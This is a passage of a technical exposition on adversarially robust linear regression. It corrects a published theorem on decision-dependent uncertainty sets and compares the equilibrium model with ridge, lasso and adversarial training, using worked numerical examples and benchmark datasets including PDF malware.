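All learners use the same model here, so θⱼ will now stand for the coefficient of feature j, and δⱼ for column j of Δ, which lists the changes to that feature across all files. Tong and colleagues define U by a limit on every entry of the matrix ΔᵀΔ:

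|δⱼᵀδₖ| ≤ c|θⱼθₖ| for all features j and k,

where c is the penalty constant of the convex problem. Taking j = k gives ‖δⱼ‖ ≤ √c|θⱼ|. The other limits then hold automatically, because |δⱼᵀδₖ| is never more than ‖δⱼ‖ times ‖δₖ‖. So the adversary may change each feature column by a total length of at most √c|θⱼ|. In the running example, c = 1.5 and θ* = 1, and the adversary may change the two feature values by any amounts whose squares add up to at most 1.5.

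In standard robust optimisation, the learner fixes U before comparing models. Here U depends on θ, and a learner who halves a coefficient also halves the disturbance that the adversary may apply to that feature. *A Computational Study for Solving Decision-Dependent Robust Problems as Bilevel Optimization Problems* (Lefebvre, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) surveys problems of this kind. One of the uncertainty sets it covers, which Poss introduced in 2013, has a budget that grows with the size of the decision, so decisions with few nonzero entries face less uncertainty.

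*Optimization under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2016) proves that even linear problems become NP-complete when a polyhedral uncertainty set (one with flat faces) shifts linearly with the decision, although they are tractable when the set is fixed. This result still allows easy special cases, and the problem in Theorem 6 is one because a simple formula gives the worst disturbance.

### The worst disturbance, column by column

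The formula comes from Xu, Caramanis and Mannor (2008), in *Robust Regression and Lasso*, whose analysis Tong and colleagues follow. Suppose the adversary may change feature column j by a length of at most bⱼ. Then for any fixed θ, the greatest possible length of the error is

max ‖y − (X + Δ)θ‖ = ‖y − Xθ‖ + Σⱼ bⱼ|θⱼ|.

The norm is not squared on either side. For the proof, write r = y − Xθ for the residual, the error on the untouched files. The disturbed error is r − Σⱼθⱼδⱼ. A sum of columns is never longer than the sum of their lengths, so

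‖r − Σⱼθⱼδⱼ‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + Σⱼ|θⱼ|‖δⱼ‖ ≤ ‖r‖ + Σⱼbⱼ|θⱼ|.

The adversary can reach this limit by making all the columns push in the direction of the existing error. Let u = r/‖r‖, or any column of length 1 if r is zero, and choose

δⱼ = −bⱼ sign(θⱼ) u.

The disturbed error is then r + (Σⱼbⱼ|θⱼ|)u. Both parts point the same way, so their lengths add up exactly.

When every bⱼ is the same, the penalty is that of the lasso. For Theorem 6 we need bⱼ = √c|θⱼ| instead, which turns the sum into √c‖θ‖². The worst squared loss is therefore

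(‖r‖ + √c‖θ‖²)² = ‖r‖² + 2√c‖r‖‖θ‖² + c‖θ‖⁴.

The convex problem that yields θ* has the first and last of these terms but not the middle one.

### Two errors that agree with each other

Tong and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the worst loss is ‖r‖² + c‖θ*‖⁴. They argue that the loss can't exceed this value and that the adversary can achieve it, but both arguments contain an error.

For the upper bound, Tong and colleagues replace ‖r − Δθ‖² with ‖r‖² + ‖Δθ‖², which drops the cross term, as their Lemma 3 does. For the lower bound, they choose the disturbance δⱼ = √cθⱼu, without the minus sign that Xu and colleagues have. This disturbance pushes the predictions towards the true scores, and the loss becomes (‖r‖ − √c‖θ‖²)². They then drop the cross term again and get the same value, so the two bounds seem to agree. The version in the conference proceedings has the same proof as the preprint.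 Lu (2026), in *A First Course in Sparse Optimization*, reproduces the column-wise theorem correctly, with the minus sign and unsquared norms.

In the running example, the model θ = 1 predicts 1 and 2 for files whose true scores are 2 and 3. The residual is (1, 1), with length √2. The adversary has a budget of √1.5, or about 1.22, which is enough to change both inputs by 0.87:

| Disturbance at θ = 1 | Altered inputs | Loss |
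|---|---|---|
| None | 1 and 2 | 2 |
| The one in the published proof | 1.87 and 2.87 | 0.036 |
| One up, one down | 1.87 and 1.13 | 3.5 |
| The worst one | 0.13 and 1.13 | 6.96 |

The theorem gives a worst loss of 2 + 1.5 = 3.5, but the true worst loss is (√2 + √1.5)² ≈ 6.96. The disturbance used as the worst case in the proof nearly eliminates the error.

The one-up-one-down disturbance gives a value of 3.5 because it is perpendicular to the residual, and by Pythagoras' theorem the squared lengths of perpendicular vectors add. Theorem 6 would therefore be correct if the adversary could use only disturbances perpendicular to the learner's existing error, but then it could never push in the most harmful direction. The value 3.5 is also the average of 0.036 and 6.96, so the convex problem minimises the expected loss when a disturbance of the permitted size is equally likely to help or hurt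 the learner. That is a reasonable objective, but it isn't the worst-case loss.

An incorrect value for the worst loss does not by itself make θ* the wrong model, since two different functions can have the same minimiser. Here they don't. The true worst-case length is

√(5θ² − 16θ + 13) + √1.5 θ²,

which is lowest at θ = 0.88. The equilibrium model θ* = 1 therefore does not solve the robust problem in Theorem 6. It comes close, though, with a worst loss of 6.96 compared with 6.86 at the optimum.

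The theorem also fails if Tong and colleagues meant the set to stay fixed at the one for θ*, with a budget of 1.22 for every model. The best coefficient is then 1.47, with a worst loss of 5.45. On this common budget, a coefficient of 0.88 does worse than 1, with a worst loss of 7.56. It did better when the set moved with the model only because the smaller coefficient made the adversary weaker.

### The right radius for the moving set

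The equilibrium model does solve a problem of the same form with a different constant in place of √c. To find it, we can compare the conditions for a minimum. Suppose that θ* is nonzero and lies inside Θ, and write r* for its residual. The equation that θ* satisfies in the convex problem then reads

Xᵀr* = 2c‖θ*‖²θ*.

The right side is nonzero when c is positive, so r* is nonzero too, and we can safely divide by its length.

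Now let the adversary change feature column j by at most γ|θⱼ|, where γ is a fixed number. By the column-wise theorem, the learner has to minimise ‖y − Xθ‖ + γ‖θ‖². The gradient of this function is

−Xᵀr/‖r‖ + 2γθ.

Inserting the condition for θ* turns the gradient into (2γ − 2c‖θ*‖²/‖r*‖)θ*, which is zero when

γ = c‖θ*‖²/‖r*‖.

The function is strictly convex, so θ* is its only minimiser. In the running example, γ = 1.5/√2 ≈ 1.06, slightly less than the 1.22 in the theorem, and the worst loss at θ* is 6.13. If the boundary of Θ restricts the choice, the result still holds as long as r* isn't zero, because the gradients of the two problems at θ* differ only by the positive factor 2‖r*‖.

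Dividing γ by √c shows when the original theorem is right:

γ/√c = √(c‖θ*‖⁴ / ‖r*‖²).

This is the square root of the penalty divided by the squared loss, both at θ*. Theorem 6 holds for a nonzero θ* inside Θ only if the two are equal. If the penalty is smaller than the squared loss, as in the running example (1.5 and 2), the stated radius is too large and the model has less protection than the theorem states. If the penalty is larger, the model has more protection.

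### A guarantee over a fixed set

A moving set is an awkward basis for a guarantee because each model is tested against different disturbances. However, θ* also solves a standard robust problem with a fixed set. In this problem, the adversary can choose any Δ whose Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared changes) is at most ρ, and can divide this budget among files and features as it likes. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* (2026) treats more general rules for dividing a budget among files.

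For this set, Bertsimas and Copenhaver (2014), in *Characterization of the equivalence of robustification and regularization*, give the worst error as

max ‖y − (X + Δ)θ‖ = ‖y − Xθ‖ + ρ‖θ‖.

The reasoning is much the same as for single columns. The change in the predictions, Δθ, can't be longer than ρ‖θ‖, and the disturbance −ρuθᵀ/‖θ‖ reaches that length in the direction that increases the error most. El Ghaoui and Lebret studied a slightly stronger adversary in the 1990s, who can also alter the true scores. Bertsimas and colleagues report that the penalty in that case is ρ√(‖θ‖² + 1).

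The gradient is now −Xᵀr/‖r‖ + ρθ/‖θ‖. We again insert the condition for θ* and find that the gradient is zero when

ρ = 2c‖θ*‖³/‖r*‖.

The function ‖y − Xθ‖ + ρ‖θ‖ is convex, so θ* is a global minimiser. In the running example, ρ = 3/√2 ≈ 2.12, so no other coefficient has a lower worst-case loss over all disturbances of total size up to 2.12.

This radius is exactly twice the total disturbance γ‖θ*‖ that the moving set allows at θ*. With the moving set, a learner has two reasons to shrink its coefficients. Smaller coefficients respond less to a given disturbance, and they also reduce the disturbance the adversary may use. Only the first reason applies with a fixed set, so the fixed set must be twice as large to produce the same model.

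The game is therefore still linked to robust optimisation, but a learner can't calculate the protected radius from the attack parameters alone, although Theorem 6 suggests it can. Both γ and ρ depend on θ* and r*, so the learner has to fit the model before it can determine what the model protects against.

The data can change ρ a lot even when θ* stays the same. Suppose the true scores of the two files were 5.6 and 1.2 instead of 2 and 3, with the attacker still aiming two points too high. The least-squares coefficient would still be 1.6, c would still be 1.5 and θ* would still be 1. But the squared loss at θ* would be 21.8 instead of 2, and ρ would fall from 2.12 to 0.64. When the errors are already large, a small disturbance that increases them adds a lot to the squared loss, so the same amount of shrinkage corresponds to a smaller adversary.

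Tong and colleagues use their theorem to argue for overestimating the attacker, since a larger c would enlarge the uncertainty set. The corrected radii put a limit on this argument. For the original two files, they change with c as follows:

| Penalty constant c | Equilibrium coefficient θ* | Stated constant √c | Corrected constant γ | Fixed radius ρ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.015 | 1.58 | 0.12 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
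| 0.15 | 1.43 | 0.39 | 0.51 | 1.47 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.22 | 1.06 | 2.12 |
| 15 | 0.56 | 3.87 | 1.97 | 2.20 |

Raising c from 1.5 to 15 nearly halves the coefficient but increases the fixed radius by less than 4 per cent. The radius has little room to grow, because the best response to any radius above 2.22 is to ignore the feature. In general, the condition for θ* gives the radius as ρ = ‖Xᵀr*‖/‖r*‖. With one feature, however strong an attacker the learner assumes, this cannot exceed the length of the feature column, which is √5 ≈ 2.24 here.

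The guarantee is also weak at the larger radii. With ρ = 2.12, the adversary can move the inputs from 1 and 2 to −0.5 and 0.5. The equilibrium model then has a loss of 12.5, barely below the 13 of a model that ignores the feature.

Finally, X and y in the robust problem are the training data, so the disturbances apply to the training inputs. The guarantee covers new files only to the extent that they resemble the training files.

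### The attacker and the adversary

Lefebvre and colleagues use Goerigk and colleagues' result that problems with decision-dependent uncertainty can be rewritten as leader–follower problems. The robust problem is thus another game in which the learner moves first, but its adversary tries to maximise the error instead of bringing predictions close to a target, and its changes are limited by a budget instead of carrying a cost.

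The best moves of the attacker and the adversary look surprisingly similar. When all n learners use θ, we can rearrange the formula for the attacker's best response into

X* − X = n(z − Xθ)θᵀ / (λ + n‖θ‖²).

The adversary with the fixed budget ρ chooses

Δ = ρ(Xθ − y)θᵀ / (‖Xθ − y‖‖θ‖).

Both changes are a column vector multiplied by θᵀ, so both opponents change the features in proportion to the learner's coefficients. The shape of Tong and colleagues' moving set, which limits the change in each column to √c|θⱼ|, is therefore sensible. However, the attacker moves each file's prediction towards its target, while the adversary moves it further from the true score.

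The difference matters a great deal in the running example. The table compares the two opponents when all five learners use θ* = 1. The attackers alter every file and have an attack cost of 4, as in threat A:

| Opponent | Total change to the inputs | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2 |
| Attacker who wants scores 2 points too high | 2.36 | 0.89 |
| Attacker who wants scores 2 points too low | 0.79 | 4.84 |
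| Adversary with the corrected moving budget | 1.06 | 6.13 |
| Adversary with the fixed budget | 2.12 | 12.5 |

The first attacker reduces the learners' loss by pushing up scores that were too low. With the same total change of 2.36, an adversary would have raised the loss to 14.2. The first attacker's attack lies outside the original uncertainty set and both corrected ones, so neither guarantee applies to it and neither explains the low loss. Under threat B, which halves the attacker's penalty for changes, the total change rises to 3.03.

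The second attacker behaves like an adversary with a budget of 0.79. Its targets are 0 and 1, and the honest predictions of 1 and 2 lie halfway between these targets and the true scores of 2 and 3. Moving the predictions towards the targets therefore moves them directly away from the true scores. Both guarantees cover this attack. The learners use the same equilibrium model against both attackers, but one attacker causes more than five times the loss of the other.

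Ehrenberg, Ganz and Rosenfeld (2024), in *Adversaries With Incentives*, share Brückner and Scheffer's concern that defending against a purely malicious opponent can reduce accuracy needlessly. They trained one of their image classifiers on the ten-class collection CIFAR-10 to withstand worst-case changes. It classified 45.5 per cent of images correctly against a full adversary, and 69.9 per cent on average against opponents who gain only when the model mistakes each class for one particular other class. Without any attack it reached 79.8 per cent, 13.3 percentage points below the 93.1 per cent of a classifier trained in the ordinary way.

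The learners could guard against a set of possible aims instead of all possible harm. Suppose the five learners under threat A know that the attacker wants to shift every score by two points, but not in which direction. A shared coefficient of 1.28 minimises the worst-case loss over the two aims, at 4.71. The equilibrium model's worst-case loss is 4.84, slightly above the 4.80 of least squares. So the learners gain little here from knowing the possible aims, but they need much less shrinkage than the equilibrium model applies.

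Ehrenberg and colleagues also point out that a full adversary is equivalent to the worst opponent over all possible aims. The two opponents in regression are related in the same way. For any column a, some target z makes aθᵀ the attacker's best response, so some attacker would choose even the adversary's worst disturbance. For example, under threat A, an attacker who wanted scores 3.7 points too low would move the inputs to −0.5 and 0.5, as the adversary with the fixed budget does.

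We can therefore restate the fixed-set guarantee in terms of targets. The attacker's total change stays within ρ as long as

‖z − Xθ*‖ ≤ ρ(λ + n‖θ*‖²) / (n‖θ*‖).

For threat A, the right side is 2.12 × 9/5 ≈ 3.82. The target two points above the true scores is 4.24 from the honest predictions, which is outside this limit, while the target two points below is 1.41 away, which is within it.

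## What ridge, lasso and adversarial training guard against

The equilibrium model is one of several ways to shrink coefficients, and each is the best defence against some set of disturbances to the training inputs. A learner can therefore decide what somebody could plausibly do to the files and then choose the matching penalty. Lasso guards against disturbances limited feature by feature, ridge regression against disturbances limited in total over the whole table X, and adversarial training against disturbances limited file by file.

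### A budget per feature, or one for the whole table

Xu and colleagues proved that a budget of b for each feature column increases the worst-case length of the error by the lasso penalty b‖θ‖₁. A single budget ρ for the whole table increases it by the ridge-type penalty ρ‖θ‖.

With the same b, the lasso's adversary can make a larger total change. It can change each of the d feature columns by b, for a total of b√d. It uses the full budget on every feature with a nonzero coefficient, however small, while the adversary with one common budget divides it in proportion to the coefficients and so barely changes features with small ones.

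This is why lasso drops features and ridge doesn't. A feature is useful to the learner if its column points partly in the direction of the remaining error. If a change of length b can remove that part, the adversary can make the feature useless, and the robust choice is to give it a coefficient of exactly zero. In the earlier example, XᵀX has 9 and 1 on its diagonal, and least squares gives both features a coefficient of 1. Ridge with μ = 3 cuts the coefficients to 0.75 and 0.25. Lasso with ν = 2 cuts the stronger feature's coefficient only to 0.89 but sets the weaker one's to 0.

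Xu and colleagues recommend separate column budgets when a noisy preprocessing step produces the features and the size of the noise is known. Separate budgets also suit tampering with a data source, as when a supplier distorts one measurement in every file. The common budget is more natural if the learner does not know which features are at risk and can only guess at the total disturbance.

A learner who wants to guard against both kinds of disturbance can add the two penalties together, which gives the elastic net. Bertsimas and Copenhaver describe it as protection against a feature-wise disturbance plus a global one. Their formula for the feature-wise part limits each entry of the table, but by their own results this does not produce the lasso penalty. To produce it, the formula has to limit the length of each column.

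### The budget behind a tuned penalty

Standard software minimises the squared error plus a penalty, whereas the robust problems above contain the unsquared length. Both forms produce the same models once the weight of the penalty is adjusted, but the adjustment depends on the data. We can find it by comparing the conditions for a minimum, as for the equilibrium model. If r is the residual of the fitted model and the coefficients are not all zero, then

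b = ν / (2‖r‖) for lasso, and ρ = μ‖θ‖ / ‖r‖ for ridge.

So a learner who picks ν or μ by cross-validation has also picked a budget, usually without knowing it. In the running example, with inputs 1 and 2 and true scores 2 and 3, the learner can fit ridge regression to one file, test it on the other, then swap them. The total test error is lowest at about μ = 0.3. With that penalty, the model fitted to both files has θ = 1.51 and a residual of length 0.49, so the budget is 0.3 × 1.51/0.49, or about 0.92. If five learners use this model under threat A (all files altered, attack cost 4), the attacker changes the inputs by a total of 1.56, and the tuned penalty guards against a little over half of that.

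More training data makes the mismatch worse. The lasso weight ν that theory gives for ordinary noise grows only with the square root of the number of files m. The length of the residual grows at the same rate, so b stays about constant. But b limits the change to a whole column, so with a hundred times as many files, the typical change it allows per file is only a tenth as large. The change an attacker can make by altering one file at a time doesn't shrink as the learner collects more data.

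Bertsimas and Copenhaver worked out when a robust problem is exactly equivalent to a penalised one. It depends on whether the limit on the disturbance matches the measure of error. Suppose every entry of X may move by up to δ and the learner measures its error by Euclidean length. The worst case then lies between two lasso-type problems, with penalties δ‖θ‖₁ and √m δ‖θ‖₁. With 10,000 files, these penalties differ by a factor of 100. They also prove that when the two problems are not equivalent, the robust model may differ from every model the penalty can produce at any weight.

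### A budget for each file

The entry-by-entry limit is a case of adversarial training, which gives the adversary a budget δ for each file. This is closer to an evasion attack than the budgets of lasso and ridge are, because each malware author alters one file, and altering it heavily doesn't reduce how much others can alter theirs.

Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues (2023), in *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression*, give the most thorough account of the linear case. The learner minimises

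Σᵢ max over ‖vᵢ‖ ≤ δ of (yᵢ − (xᵢ + vᵢ)ᵀθ)²,

where xᵢ is the column of features of file i and vᵢ the change to it. (They divide by m, which does not affect the best θ.)

The inner maximum has a simple formula. Write eᵢ = yᵢ − xᵢᵀθ for the error on the untouched file. The change turns it into eᵢ − vᵢᵀθ, so the adversary only needs to know how large vᵢᵀθ can get. The dual norm gives the answer for a budget of 1:

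‖θ‖_* = max of vᵀθ over all v with ‖v‖ ≤ 1.

With a budget of δ, the shift vᵢᵀθ can take any value between −δ‖θ‖_* and δ‖θ‖_*. The adversary picks the end of this range that makes the existing error larger, and the learner's problem becomes

min over θ of Σᵢ (|eᵢ| + δ‖θ‖_*)².

The dual norm depends on how the learner measures the size of a change. If the limit is on the Euclidean length of vᵢ, the dual norm is the Euclidean length of θ. If every feature may move by up to δ, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute coefficients, ‖θ‖₁, because the adversary can move all the features at once. If the limit is on the sum of the absolute changes, the dual norm is the largest absolute coefficient, because the adversary can do the most damage by changing only the feature with that coefficient.

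Assuming the wrong norm for the attack can lead to choosing the wrong model. The ridge coefficients above are (0.75, 0.25) and the lasso coefficients are (0.89, 0). An adversary who can move each feature by 1 can shift the ridge prediction by 1.00 and the lasso prediction by 0.89, so lasso is safer. If the Euclidean length of the change is limited to 1 instead, the shifts are 0.79 and 0.89, so ridge is safer.

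### Exact fits and empty models

Multiplying out the square separates the loss into three sums:

Σeᵢ² + 2δ‖θ‖_* Σ|eᵢ| + mδ²‖θ‖_*².

The first term is the least-squares loss and the last is a penalty on the coefficients alone. The middle term multiplies the absolute errors by the size of the coefficients, so the model can stay exactly on a data point while δ changes, which doesn't happen with lasso or ridge. Near a perfect fit, a squared error grows so slowly that even a tiny ridge penalty moves the model away from it. An absolute error grows at a constant rate from zero, which can be enough to keep the model on the point.

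The running example shows this clearly. For δ = 0, the coefficient is 1.6. It falls to 1.5 at δ = 0.19, where the model predicts the second file's score of 3 exactly, and it stays at 1.5 until δ reaches 1.45. Then it drops quickly. At δ = 1.5 the loss for coefficients between 0 and 1.5 is

(2 + 0.5θ)² + (3 − 0.5θ)²,

which is lowest at θ = 1, the same as the equilibrium model. At δ = 1.6 it is (2 + 0.6θ)² + (3 − 0.4θ)², which is lowest at θ = 0.

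When there are more features than files, the model can fit all the files at once. Ribeiro and colleagues prove that, if the rows of X are linearly independent, adversarial training fits the training data perfectly for every δ up to a threshold. Among the models that fit perfectly, it selects the one with the smallest ‖θ‖_*. The threshold is 1/(m max|αᵢ|), where α is the column vector that maximises αᵀy subject to ‖Xᵀα‖ ≤ 1. Ridge regression approaches its perfect fit only as μ goes to zero.

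The running example with only its first file shows why the change is abrupt. The learner then minimises |2 − θ| + δ|θ|, which is a straight line with slope δ − 1 between θ = 0 and θ = 2. If δ is below 1, the minimum is at θ = 2, where the fit is perfect. If δ is above 1, the minimum is at θ = 0. Ribeiro and colleagues saw the same kind of jump in simulations with 60 data points and 200 features, where the training error vanished at the predicted threshold.

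Here, a perfect fit to the training data is the best protection against small disturbances, although it usually suggests overfitting. In simulations with 60 data points, the perfectly fitting model was optimal for larger attack budgets as the number of features grew. This holds only if the norm used in training matches the attack. If the model's coefficients have the smallest Euclidean norm but the attacker can change every feature a little, the bound on the damage grows with the square root of the number of features.

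At the other end, adversarial training gives every feature a coefficient of zero exactly when

δ ≥ ‖Xᵀy‖ / Σ|yᵢ|.

For a very small step from zero to θ, the loss changes to first order by −2yᵀXθ + 2δ‖θ‖_*Σ|yᵢ|, and the condition requires that no direction makes this negative. In the running example, this gives the threshold of 8/5 = 1.6 found above. The equilibrium penalty never shrinks the coefficient to zero, because the fourth power is extremely flat near zero. Even if c rises from 1.5 to 15,000, the coefficient is still 0.06.

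The zero threshold limits how far a learner can prepare for an attacker by raising δ. Under threat A, the attacker changes each input by 1.67 when all five learners use θ = 1. A learner that sets δ to 1.67 to cover that change discards the feature and has a loss of 13, whereas the attack would have produced a loss of 0.89.

### How close it comes to lasso and ridge

The differences between these methods can be hard to see on real data with more data points than features. Ribeiro and colleagues fitted all the methods to data on 442 diabetes patients, predicting disease progression from ten variables such as age, blood pressure and blood measurements. As they varied the strength of each method, the coefficients from adversarial training with a limit on each feature followed almost the same paths as lasso's, including the exact zeros. With a Euclidean limit, the coefficients resembled ridge's,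 except that they reached zero at a finite δ.

Part of the explanation is a special case in which the absolute errors add up to a constant. Suppose the true scores are all positive, every feature has an average of zero, and the coefficients are small enough that no prediction exceeds the true score. Then all the errors are positive. Their sum is Σyᵢ − Σxᵢᵀθ, and the second part is zero because the features average out. The loss is therefore

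Σeᵢ² + 2δ‖θ‖_* Σyᵢ + mδ²‖θ‖_*².

This is the squared loss plus a penalty that depends only on ‖θ‖_*, so lasso or ridge with some weight gives the same model.

The diabetes scores are positive, but many programs subtract the average from the scores as well as the features, and the special case then no longer applies. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that the solutions are still approximately the same if the features are distributed symmetrically around zero. The features in the running example are 1 and 2, which don't average to zero. The coefficient there stays at 1.5 over a wide range of δ in which a ridge coefficient would keep shrinking.

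### A ridge penalty that changes during training

Learners often fit large models by stochastic gradient descent, which corrects the coefficients a little after each new data point. *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* (Sabelli, 2026) analyses this process for adversarial training with a Euclidean budget, Gaussian inputs and a very large number of features. At each moment, the average correction is the same as for ridge regression with a learning rate and penalty that change during training.

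Let q be the length of the coefficient vector divided by the typical (root-mean-square) error. The ridge penalty, per data point, is then

(δ² + √(2/π) δ/q) / (1 + √(2/π) δq).

For δ = 0.5, the penalty is 0.87 when the typical error is twice the length of the coefficients, and 0.25 when it is half that length. The penalty therefore shrinks the coefficients strongly when the model fits poorly and weakens as the fit improves, while the learning rate rises. If q converges, the final model is the ridge model with the penalty at that limiting value of q.

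The equilibrium model's ridge penalty, 2c‖θ*‖², rises with the coefficients and does not depend directly on the errors. If the coefficients grow while the typical error stays the same, the equilibrium penalty gets stronger and the adversarial one gets weaker. The two methods can agree at one budget, as they do at δ = 1.5 in the running example, and diverge at smaller or larger budgets.

Sabelli also finds that no constant learning rate guarantees steady progress towards the best adversarial model. A small enough constant rate does guarantee steady progress for ordinary least squares without noise.

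### Between shared and equal budgets

Ridge's adversary can spend its whole budget on one file, while the adversary in adversarial training has the same budget for every file. *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training* connects the two through the Wasserstein distance, which measures how much work it takes to turn one distribution into another. Think of the training files as m equal heaps of sand. To turn them into a different distribution, we have to move sand, and the p-Wasserstein distance is the smallest possible value of

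(average of distanceᵖ)^(1/p)

over all ways of moving it. The learner guards against every distribution within a distance δ of the training data. The true scores have to stay as they are.

For p from 2 to infinity, the paper proves that the worst average loss is

max over t₁, …, tₘ of the average of (|eᵢ| + tᵢ‖θ‖_*)²,

where the budgets tᵢ are not negative and the average of tᵢᵖ is at most δᵖ. This is adversarial training with budgets that may differ between files. As p goes to infinity, the condition becomes tᵢ ≤ δ for every file, and we are back at equal budgets. For p below 2 the worst loss is infinite, because the adversary can move a tiny fraction of the sand so far that its squared loss outgrows the cost of moving it.

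At p = 2, the files share one budget for squared changes, and the adversary does best to divide it in proportion to the errors. For θ = 0.5 in the running example, the errors are 1.5 and 2, and δ = 1.5 splits into budgets of 1.27 and 1.70. The worst average loss is then

(√(average of eᵢ²) + δ‖θ‖_*)².

With the Euclidean norm, minimising this is the robust form of ridge with ρ = √m δ. With a limit on each feature, it is the square-root lasso (the lasso problem with an unsquared error), which Belloni and colleagues introduced in 2011.

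The two ends of the range give these coefficients in the running example:

| Radius δ | Equal budgets (p = ∞) | Shared budget (p = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.50 | 1.53 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 1.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.55 | 0.50 | 0.61 |
| 1.6 | 0 | 0 |

They agree at δ = 1.5 because both errors at θ = 1 equal 1, so an adversary with a shared budget also divides it equally. A shared budget permits everything that equal budgets permit, so its worst loss is at least as high for every θ. The two worst losses are the same at θ = 1, which is the best choice for equal budgets, so θ = 1 is also the best choice for the shared budget. The same argument applies to every p in between. The radius 1.5 also matches the fixed budget of 2.12 found earlier for the equilibrium model, since 1.5 × √2 ≈ 2.12.

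With a shared budget, the coefficient reaches zero at a slightly smaller δ, ‖Xᵀy‖/(√m‖y‖) ≈ 1.57. When there are more features than files, the largest δ that still gives a perfect fit is the same for all p above 2 and usually slightly higher for p = 2.

### Choosing the radius for accuracy

So far δ has described an attacker. It can also serve as a tuning parameter for data that nobody has altered, and here adversarial training has an advantage over lasso. The theory for lasso requires a weight above a multiple of the noise in the true scores, which the learner rarely knows. Ribeiro and colleagues prove an error bound for adversarial training with a limit on each feature if

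δ > 3 max|Xᵀε| / Σ|εᵢ|,

where ε is the column of noise and the maximum is over the features. Doubling the noise doubles both the top and the bottom, so the right δ stays the same. The expanded loss shows the reason. The middle sum multiplies the penalty by the absolute errors, so the penalty becomes heavier by itself when the data are noisy.

They tried this on genetic data from wheat, replacing the unknown noise with random normal numbers and computing δ from the formula. The resulting model performed about as well as lasso with a cross-validated weight. *A Robust Optimization Approach to Sparse Principal Component Analysis* (Vävinggren, Bach and colleagues, 2026) uses the same property to summarise many variables by a few combinations of some of them. Ordinary cross-validation is hard to apply to that task because there are no true scores to predict.

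The Wasserstein paper extends the property to all p from 2 to infinity. It assumes that a linear model with Gaussian noise generated the scores, and measures error as the average squared difference between the fitted predictions and those of the true model. If δ shrinks in proportion to 1/√m, this error falls at least as fast as 1/√m. It falls at least as fast as 1/m if there is a limit on each feature, only a few true coefficients are nonzero and the features aren't too closely related. With a hundred times as many files, the upper bound on the error falls to a tenth of its value in the general case and to a hundredth under these extra conditions.

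The rates are the same for every p, and simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and infinity agreed with them. But the rates are upper bounds, so some value of p may still do much better on particular data. They also apply only to clean data. The radius that achieves them shrinks to zero as the amount of data grows, so the protection against a change of fixed size disappears too.

Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues (2025) therefore recommend a radius proportional to 1/√m for clean data and a fixed radius, proportional to the expected attack, for robustness. Their paper, *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features*, extends adversarial training to curved relationships. A kernel method first turns each input into a long, possibly infinite, list of new features and then fits a linear function f to them. Finding the worst change to the original input is generally intractable, so Ribeiro and colleagues let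 the adversary change the new features directly, by a length of at most δ, which brings back the simple formula (|y − f(x)| + δ‖f‖)².

This adversary is at least as strong as one who can only change the input, if every permitted change of input moves the new features by no more than δ. Minimising the formula therefore also limits the damage from the input attack. The formula is somewhat more conservative than necessary, because the adversary can choose features that no real input would produce.

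The model can be fitted by solving a series of weighted ridge problems. In each round, a file with error eᵢ gets the weight (|eᵢ| + δ‖f‖)/|eᵢ|, so files that the model already fits closely count for more. The ridge penalty also changes each round. In the linear running example with δ = 1.5, the procedure settles at θ = 1, with a weight of 2.5 for each file and a total ridge penalty of 7.5. Dividing the weights and the penalty by 2.5 gives the plain ridge problem with a penalty of 3, the same as in the equilibrium model.

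## Comparing the models under attack and setting the attack parameters

The robustness guarantees for ridge, lasso and adversarial training all concern disturbances to the training inputs, but the main concern is how large a learner's errors will be on new inputs that an attacker has altered. Tong and colleagues measured these errors in simulations on three data sets, using the same five learners on each.

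### The test procedure

They split each data set into equal halves, fitted every model on one half, and applied the attacker's best-response formula to the other half. This gives the optimal attack on files the models have not seen. They then calculated the root mean square error

RMSE = √( [β‖X*θ − y‖² + (1 − β)‖Xθ − y‖²] / N ),

where N is the number of test files. The top of the fraction is the learner's cost from the game, so the RMSE is a typical error per file, averaged over altered and untouched files according to how common each is. In the running example (inputs 1 and 2, true scores 2 and 3, targets two points too high), a cost of 4.51 for least squares under threat A corresponds to an RMSE of √(4.51/2) ≈ 1.50.

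The weighted error can hide how a model's loss is split between altered and untouched files. Under threat B (β = 0.25, λ = 2), least squares has a loss of 5.89 on altered files and 0.20 on untouched ones, while the equilibrium model has losses of 2.61 and 2.00. The equilibrium model more than halves the loss on altered files but makes large errors on the untouched ones, which are three quarters of the total. A learner should therefore also check the error on untouched files, which the experiments give in the results for β = 0.

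### Three data sets

The red wine data contain physical and chemical measurements and quality scores from 0 to 10. The Boston data contain house prices in thousands of dollars, with features such as the local crime rate and the average number of rooms. For the malware data, Tong and colleagues sampled 3,000 malicious and 3,000 harmless PDF files from a collection of 18,658. The open-source tool peepdf supplied the "true" scores from 0 to 10, so the models learn to reproduce that tool's scores.

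| | Red wine | Boston housing | PDF malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances | 1,599 | 506 | 6,000 |
| Features | 11 | 13 | 10 principal components |
| Mean true score | 5.64 | 22.53 | 5.56 |
| Standard deviation | 0.81 | 9.20 | 2.66 |
| Attack target | 4.05 above the true score, at most 10 | 18.40 above | 5.32 below if malicious, unchanged if harmless |

The targets are five standard deviations above the true score for wine and two standard deviations away from the true value for the other data sets. Tong and colleagues chose an unrealistic target for wine so that the altered wines would differ clearly from ordinary ones.

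The means and standard deviations also provide a scale for judging any model's error. A learner that always predicted the average score would be unaffected by attacks on the features, and its RMSE would equal the standard deviation, which is 0.81 for wine. If the attacker got exactly the predictions it wanted, the RMSE would be about 4. A linear model with all its coefficients at zero and no constant term would do even worse, with an RMSE of √(5.64² + 0.81²) ≈ 5.70. The value of shrinkage therefore depends heavily on whether the model has a constant that the attacker can't alter. The game's formulas don't include one, and Tong and colleagues did not compare their model with the plain average.

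### Results with known parameters

In the first set of experiments, the learners knew β, λ and z exactly. Tong and colleagues compared the equilibrium model with ordinary least squares, ridge and lasso, and chose the ridge and lasso penalties by cross-validation. For red wine, they repeated the comparison 50 times with new random splits and averaged the results.

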